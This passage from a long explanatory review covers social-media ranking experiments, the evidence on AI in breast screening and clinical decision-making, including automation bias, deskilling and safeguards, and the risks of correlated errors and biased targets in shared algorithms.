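| Uprank Bridging | – | – | – | – | – |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | – | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | – | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | – |
| Diverse Approval | – | – | – | −0.51 | – |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | – | – |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. On average, people felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and this gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That change was not significant at the 5% level by itself, although the paper's abstract presents it as part of the significant result. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the ranker that also demoted toxic posts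 had the largest effect. Support for political violence and empathy for the other party did not change. Even the people who received extra news did no better on a quiz about recent headlines.

Users' scores on the experience index fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations overall, with the largest drops among people who received surprising posts or extra news. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones that users valued.

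The platforms' losses were also small. Three rankers cut time on Facebook by 22 to 27 seconds a day, or about 7 or 8% of the average in the experiment. The ranker that demoted toxic posts raised time on X by 16%, which suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise time on the site. The researchers conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily hurting its business. Their results give this some support, since neither ranker that significantly reduced polarisation had a significant effect on total time across the three sites. But this evidence is limited because the extension worked only on computers, and participants may have used their phones more or less to compensate.

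The paper's overall figures for time may be wrong. It reports averages over all five rankers of −0.37 minutes for Facebook, +0.32 for X and −0.20 for Reddit. But its supplementary tables give almost exactly the same numbers for the two bridging rankers alone, and the five separate estimates for X average only about +0.13. One set of figures may have ended up in the wrong row, so the results for individual rankers are safer to use.

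Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the sample, which included keeping it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which reduces the risk of bias in comparing them, but people who keep a research extension for months may be unusual.

### Mental health

Much of the concern about feeds and mental health comes from correlations. Stray and colleagues cite a study that questioned Twitter users repeatedly during their daily lives and found lower wellbeing in the short term when they used the site. This design is better than comparing heavy users with light users because it can compare the same person at different times. It still can't separate cause from effect, since someone may open the app because they already feel bad, for example after an argument at work.

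The experiments on X and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both measured wellbeing, and neither found an effect. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and happiness. Judging by their reported P value, they could have missed a decline in wellbeing of up to about 0.1 standard deviations from switching the algorithm on.

Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the World Health Organization's five-question index, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life. The average effect of their rankers was −0.003 standard deviations, and given the standard error, an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. This is the stronger of the two results because of the experiment's length and precision, but the rankers were built to reduce political conflict. A ranker that demoted posts about extreme dieting or showed people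 less after midnight might have a different effect.

Changes to the feed affect momentary emotions more readily. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, people who answered questions inside the feed rated their anger 5.1 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness 3.7 points lower. Adding hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. The survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference. Stray and colleagues also asked about anger, sadness and disgust inside the feed and found no effect, but they received few answers.

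Together, these results suggest that a feed can upset people while they are reading it without changing how they feel in general. They don't rule out serious harm to a minority, because the average would barely change if a feed badly affected one user in a hundred and had no effect on the rest.

### Years, teenagers and whole societies

The longest of these experiments on ranking lasted about six months, and most participants had probably used the platforms for years before it began. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is enough, because industry experience suggests users adjust to a new algorithm within about three. That may be true of habits such as how long people scroll. The argument is less convincing for the process Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which people follow new accounts and each one changes what they see next. Such effects could build up over several years or fade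 as people lose interest, and no experiment has run long enough to test either possibility.

Teenagers are also missing from these experiments. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. recruited only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about teenagers, the age group at the centre of Meta's settlement with the attorneys general. Teenagers use different platforms for different purposes, so researchers cannot infer their reactions from those of middle-aged people reading about politics.

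Effects on a whole society are the hardest to measure, because an experiment detects only differences between its groups. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts and politicians respond by becoming angrier, people in the control group will hear the same politicians on television as people in the treatment group. Both groups will change together, and the experiment will record no effect.

The same problem could hide benefits. Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarisation more if a platform used them for everyone, since less polarised users share less polarising content and people who post for a living would have a reason to post constructively. That is plausible, but those people might also learn to imitate whatever the ranker scores as compassionate. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire communities chosen at random, including the politicians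 and journalists who post there.

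## How medical AI enters clinical decisions and how clinicians respond

Most hospital AI affects patients only through the clinicians who act on its output, whereas a social media feed reaches its user directly. In breast screening, a large randomised trial found that software can help radiologists detect more cancers. Other experiments have found that clinicians often follow software when it is wrong, which makes them a weaker safeguard than hospitals might hope.

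### From patient data to action

Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to warn of a serious infection. Every hour the software recalculates each patient's score from the latest entries in the electronic record. If the score passes the hospital's threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen, and the nurse examines the patient, calls a doctor or dismisses the alert. The patient benefits only if the alert changes what the staff do, so a correct warning helps little if the nurse has already called the doctor.

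Hospitals can describe the quality of the alerts with these measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alert.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who do not trigger one.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right.

Suppose the software monitors 100,000 patients, 2% of whom have the infection, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It detects 1,600 of the 2,000 infected patients and misses 400. It also raises false alarms for 10% of the 98,000 uninfected patients, or 9,800 people. Only 1,600 of the 11,400 alerts, or 14%, are correct.

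The middle column below shows what might happen if the committee raised the threshold. The last column shows what might happen at the original threshold if 20% of the patients had the infection.

| Per 100,000 patients | Original threshold | Higher threshold | Original threshold, sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 80% |
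| Specificity | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Infections found | 1,600 | 1,200 | 16,000 |
| Infections missed | 400 | 800 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 2,940 | 8,000 |
| Alerts that are right | 14% | 29% | 67% |

A hospital needs to know how common a disease is among its own patients, as well as the software's sensitivity and specificity, to estimate what share of alerts will be correct. The same software can therefore seem reliable in intensive care, where the disease is more common, and useless on an ordinary ward.

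The low share of correct alerts leads to alert fatigue, in which staff who receive many false alarms stop paying attention to alerts. At the original threshold, nurses would get about six false alarms for every correct alert, so a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time. If each check took ten minutes, nurses would spend 1,900 hours on alerts, more than 1,600 of them on patients without the infection. If they came to ignore half the alerts at random, they would check only 800 infected patients because of an alert. The combined sensitivity of the software and nurses would then be 40%, even though the software's own sensitivity would still be 80%.

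These invented figures are plausible. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that only 12% of alerts were correct in an outside test of a sepsis model used by hundreds of American hospitals. In the invented example, raising the threshold would spare the nurses most of the false alarms but miss another 400 infections. The right setting depends on how dangerous a missed infection is and how many alerts the nurses can check properly.

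A threshold that works on old records may also need changing when the software goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms (breast X-rays) from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. They had to recalibrate the threshold because the new data differed from the old.

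### The evidence from breast screening

In Sweden's standard screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

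Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Since some of the extra cancers might have been harmless, the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

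Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers wanted to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that one radiologist with AI can read most mammograms without a large increase in missed cancers. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as established.

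The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (P = 0.031), but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening (1.4 more per 1,000 women) rather than from having fewer interval cancers (0.2 fewer per 1,000). Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have made the woman ill. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which is mildly reassuring because in-situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

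The German PRAIM study was much larger, but radiologists chose whether to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists read it with the AI software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

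The adjustment matters a great deal. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before anyone opened them, and some radiologists read those with the AI software, then switched to another program for the rest. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their planned analysis. Without the adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the comparison group (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4) and a smaller lead in cancers found (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0). Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including a test that replaced the AI with a placebo and, as it should, found almost no effect. These checks make the result credible, but unlike MASAI's results, it depends on the adjustment. At least one of the study's authors also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

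More than half of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Doctors usually treat it, although some cases would never spread. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 of these cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

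### What clinicians do with wrong advice

A radiologist made the final decision in both screening programmes. Hospitals often rely on this arrangement to catch the software's mistakes, but it works only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes it harder for them to do so.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested radiologists for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

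| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The drop in accuracy would probably be smaller in a real clinic, where patients' health is at stake. But clinicians might trust a real system more if it was wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would make its rare errors harder to catch.

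*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger, randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held in practice, AI would reduce overall accuracy once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased.

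Software can also mislead a clinician by failing to raise an alert. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

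The same problem may have affected routine work in PRAIM. The software tagged the examinations of a few women with cancer as "normal". Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or about 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where radiologists did not use the AI software for their reports, they found 25 among 107,164 tagged examinations, or about 23 per 100,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so the difference could be due to chance or selection, but it is also consistent with the tag making radiologists less careful.

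Language models add a difficulty because they present their advice as a fluent argument. Early trials mostly found that doctors underused good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, while they worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Later results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Even so, physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

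A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell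 by about 28 points.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then writes an answer with links to the passages it used. The researchers asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer and judging whether the citations supported it. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

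In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The study was not randomised, and the convincing citations may have appeared on harder questions, where physicians were initially less sure. Even so, the very large gap suggests that a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

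Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a human expert. This suggests that people are not uniquely gullible towards machines. But bad advice from one software product may reach thousands of doctors, rather than the few a colleague would advise.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day might also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to spot polyps during colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies without AI. Sánchez reports that the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of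 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of lost skill. The main objection is that the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or another change at the centres may have affected the results. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

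After the software arrived, the centres randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it, according to The Hospitalist. This should have stopped doctors from reserving the software for difficult patients, but it did not make patients seen before the software arrived comparable with those seen afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, so it provides no evidence about trainees who learn with the software from the start.

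Even if AI caused the whole decline, doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost ability. A doctor who is used to a prompt may search less actively when it is switched off, but might recover quickly. Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning doctors to several months with or without AI and then observing all of them without it. Sánchez's search found no such trial.

There is better evidence for the benefit while the software is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could therefore still benefit overall if its doctors lost some skill, provided the software worked every day. The loss would matter when the system failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it.

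### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (*AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*), Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these ideas. Accountability alone seems unlikely to be enough, because clinicians may already face legal claims for following wrong advice. Other researchers have tested several remedies, with mixed results.

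Explanations have been a poor safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their participants image-based explanations of the model's predictions. With the biased model, this group was 2.3 points more accurate than the other half, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is possible, but it would be too small to cancel the 11-point loss. Citations are easier for a physician to check than a highlighted region of an X-ray, and in the study of CORA they helped physicians accept correct advice. They would be a better safeguard if someone first checked that each cited passage supported the answer.

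Wrong AI advice also misled physicians in the trial in Pakistan, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* raises the possibility, in its review of earlier trials, that training also helps physicians make better use of correct advice.

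A warning tied to the individual case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Three other language models generated the case ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings. The signal would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, which may be more common with natural errors than with ones that researchers insert.

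Another remedy is to have the clinician decide before seeing the AI's opinion. PRAIM's software did this for mammograms it classified as suspicious. It raised an alert only after a radiologist had marked the examination as unsuspicious, and the radiologist could then accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, about one for every 117 women in the AI group, and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. At least 9% of the alerts were therefore right, a lower share than in the imaginary hospital, yet radiologists did not dismiss them all, probably partly because the alerts were rare.

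PRAIM did not compare an initial reading without AI to showing the alerts from the start, so the protective effect of reading first is unproven. The physicians who used CORA also wrote down their own answers first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. A first reading without AI records the clinician's judgement, which helps find errors later, but it doesn't stop the clinician from changing a correct judgement.

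A stricter version keeps the AI's result from the radiologists until they have finished, so it cannot influence their initial readings. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which used this design, an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that in the same study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Automation bias could still affect the meeting, but several people discuss the case there.

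Routing has the strongest evidence because a randomised trial, MASAI, tested it. The software's score determined which mammograms got a second radiologist, but every mammogram still had at least one human reader. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Radiologists found 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers despite the tag, and these would have gone undetected at that screening.

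That calculation makes routing look attractive for screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, but it is of little use for a hospital ward full of sick patients. It also assumes that a given score keeps indicating the same level of risk. When researchers used Norwegian mammograms to compare two versions of the MASAI software, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader even if the threshold stays at 10. If a programme stopped having radiologists read low-scoring mammograms, no radiologist could notice a mistake among them, and some of the missed cancers would be found only when women developed symptoms.

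## Why one error can affect a whole population

A mistake in screening software reaches every clinic that installs the software. At large scale, even rare errors happen often, second opinions that depend on the same software are less reliable as checks, and good average results can hide harm to one group.

### Rare errors become many

Suppose a system makes one serious error in every 100,000 decisions. A doctor who made 20,000 decisions a year at that rate would make one serious error every five years and would probably never see a pattern. A recommender system that made a billion decisions a day would make 10,000 serious errors a day. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those decisions at random each day would need about 100 days, on average, to find one error.

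A system can make many errors and still make fewer than the people it replaces. If it makes a billion decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong, it makes 10,000 errors a day. If people would get one in 10,000 of the same decisions wrong, they would make 100,000. But the system's 10,000 errors still need correcting, and a company that looks only at the error rate may not have hired anyone to do it.

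Tests before launch often can't detect rare harms. Suppose a trial of a medical AI product finds no harm among 3,000 patients. If the true risk were one in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of this result. One in 1,000 is therefore about the highest risk compatible with the trial at the usual 95% confidence level. More generally, the rule of three states that if n cases pass without harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. If ten million patients then use the product, the trial result is compatible with anything from no harms to about 10,000.

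To lower that bound to 100 harms among ten million patients, a trial would need 300,000 people, none of them harmed. Even MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, had only about 53,000 women in its AI group. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, its risk could still be as high as one in 18,000. Platforms can run A/B tests on far more people, but few medical trials could. The rule also holds only if later patients resemble those in the trial and the researchers would have noticed the harm. A trial that follows patients for a month can't detect harm that appears after a year.

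### Shared systems fail on the same cases

Screening programmes use two readers so that one can catch what the other misses. Suppose each reader misses 5% of cancers. If their misses are independent, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of cancers get past both readers. If both rely on the same model and repeat its mistakes, up to 5% could get past them.

| Two readers who each miss 5% of cancers | Missed by both, per 10,000 cancers |
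|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 25 |
| A tenth of cancers are hard for anyone to see | 169 |
| Both repeat the same model's mistakes | 500 |

In the middle row, each reader misses 41% of the hard cancers and 1% of the others, so each still misses 5% overall. Two readers who never influence each other can therefore miss the same cancers much more often than you would expect from multiplying their overall miss rates.

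Relying on the same model also removes a warning sign, because readers who always copied it would never disagree. Fully independent readers would disagree on 9.5% of the cancers, and each disagreement would be a reason to look again.

Algorithmic monoculture, named by analogy with planting a single crop, is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, summarises the main results. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can leave people worse off overall even if it is better than every alternative. Suppose two hospitals replace different programs that each miss 6% of cases, independently, with one program that misses 4%. Each hospital now misses fewer cases, but for a patient who visits both, the chance of being missed twice rises from 0.36% to 4%, because the hospitals now make the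 same errors.

Outcome homogenisation is a related idea, in which the same people get the same decision from separate organisations. Bommasani and colleagues documented it in 2022. One explanation is that the organisations' models share components or training data. For recommender systems, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites simulations in which people consume increasingly similar things over time, though simulated users may adapt less than real ones.

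### How closely models' errors match

Copies of one language model make very similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on 50 questions, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. With that correlation, averaging ten forecasters reduces error only as much as averaging 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Ten copies trading in a simulated market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

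Using different models gives only limited protection, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. A hospital that buys models from two vendors may therefore find that both make many of the same errors.

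Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same ones.

A hiring simulation tested how correlated errors could affect people by having 20 employers each interview a quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter, about 20% got none. If all 20 employers shared one model, 75% would get none. Only part of the 20% is a sign of shared error, because any sensible method would repeatedly reject the least suitable applicants.

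Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a similar objection to the leaderboard results. They reanalysed largely the same data, allowing for some questions being harder and some wrong answers being more tempting. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But when they restricted the analysis to OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, those models also seemed unrelated. If every model in a sample fails the same question, the analysis classifies the question as hard, so the shared weakness doesn't appear in the results. It appeared again when they added more varied models.

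Two products may miss the same patient because the case is hard or because they share a flaw. The outcome for the patient is the same, but the cause matters to the hospital because a product built differently could correct a shared flaw but would probably miss a hard case too. None of these studies tested medical products on patients, so how often such products fail together is unknown.

### The case for a shared system

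Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, but it doesn't necessarily make those ten more likely to all belong to one social group.

This argument depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms instead hired everyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance when firms used different algorithms. Cancer diagnosis resembles hiring by score, because when software misses one patient's tumour, nobody else gets a diagnosis in exchange. The argument works better for a programme with limited places.

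Hedden and Raghavan have more sympathy for the objection that several algorithms contain more information than one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals, so a hospital could run two and have a clinician review the cases on which they disagree. Hedden and Raghavan point out that one system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

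A shared system may also be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan suggest, without testing the idea, that discrimination could be easier to detect and eliminate when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking instead of on many interacting algorithms. A manufacturer can also correct one model for all its customers, while a hundred hospitals using different models would each need a separate investigation. However, an update can also introduce a new mistake for every customer, and no repair can begin until someone notices the fault.

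### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A fault is hard to notice when it affects only some patients. Suppose software misses 4% of cases among nine tenths of patients and 14% among the rest. Its overall miss rate is 5%, and a report that gives only that figure hides the difference. A trial that finds no errors is also weaker evidence of safety for a small group. If 300 of the 3,000 trial patients belonged to the smaller group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for that group, ten times the bound for the whole trial.

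*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes the best-known case. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to identify who needs them. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million people a year.

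The researchers studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th percentile.

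Outside researchers rarely see what a commercial algorithm predicts, but this team had its inputs, scores and target, and could link them to medical records. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than white patients with the same score.

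The error arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how sick the patient was. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A calibration check, which compares predictions with what happens, would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care and had less reason to trust it. This lower spending made them look healthier than they were.

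To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, so a repaired algorithm might not reach 46.5%.

A more realistic test compared three new algorithms that were trained in the same way but on different targets. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

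| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. The lower share of spending is a real drawback for a health system whose main aim is to save money.

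Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the two teams replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This supports the argument that shared systems are easier to repair, since one change could help patients across the country. But the result comes from a test on past data. As of 2019, the manufacturer had not yet put an improved version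 into use, and the study did not measure whether any patient got more care.

According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight leading insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The article also reports that the study did not name the algorithm or its developer, so a patient could not have learned from the study whether the tool had scored them.

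### What later work found

More data can make this type of error worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that an extra input can improve predictions of a stand-in, such as cost, while worsening predictions of what people need. Suppose two patients had the same medical bills last year, but one lives beside a clinic and goes there for minor complaints. The other lives two hours away, so the same bills probably indicate worse illness. An algorithm given the distance will correctly predict higher bills for the first patient but wrongly rank that patient as needier.

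Something similar may happen in disease prediction. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes but are more common in the records of people who see doctors often.

Finding a bad target may not require millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a measure called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets in the table from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The method works only if someone has already recorded a better target. Hospitals also have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day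 Hospital Readmission Models*.

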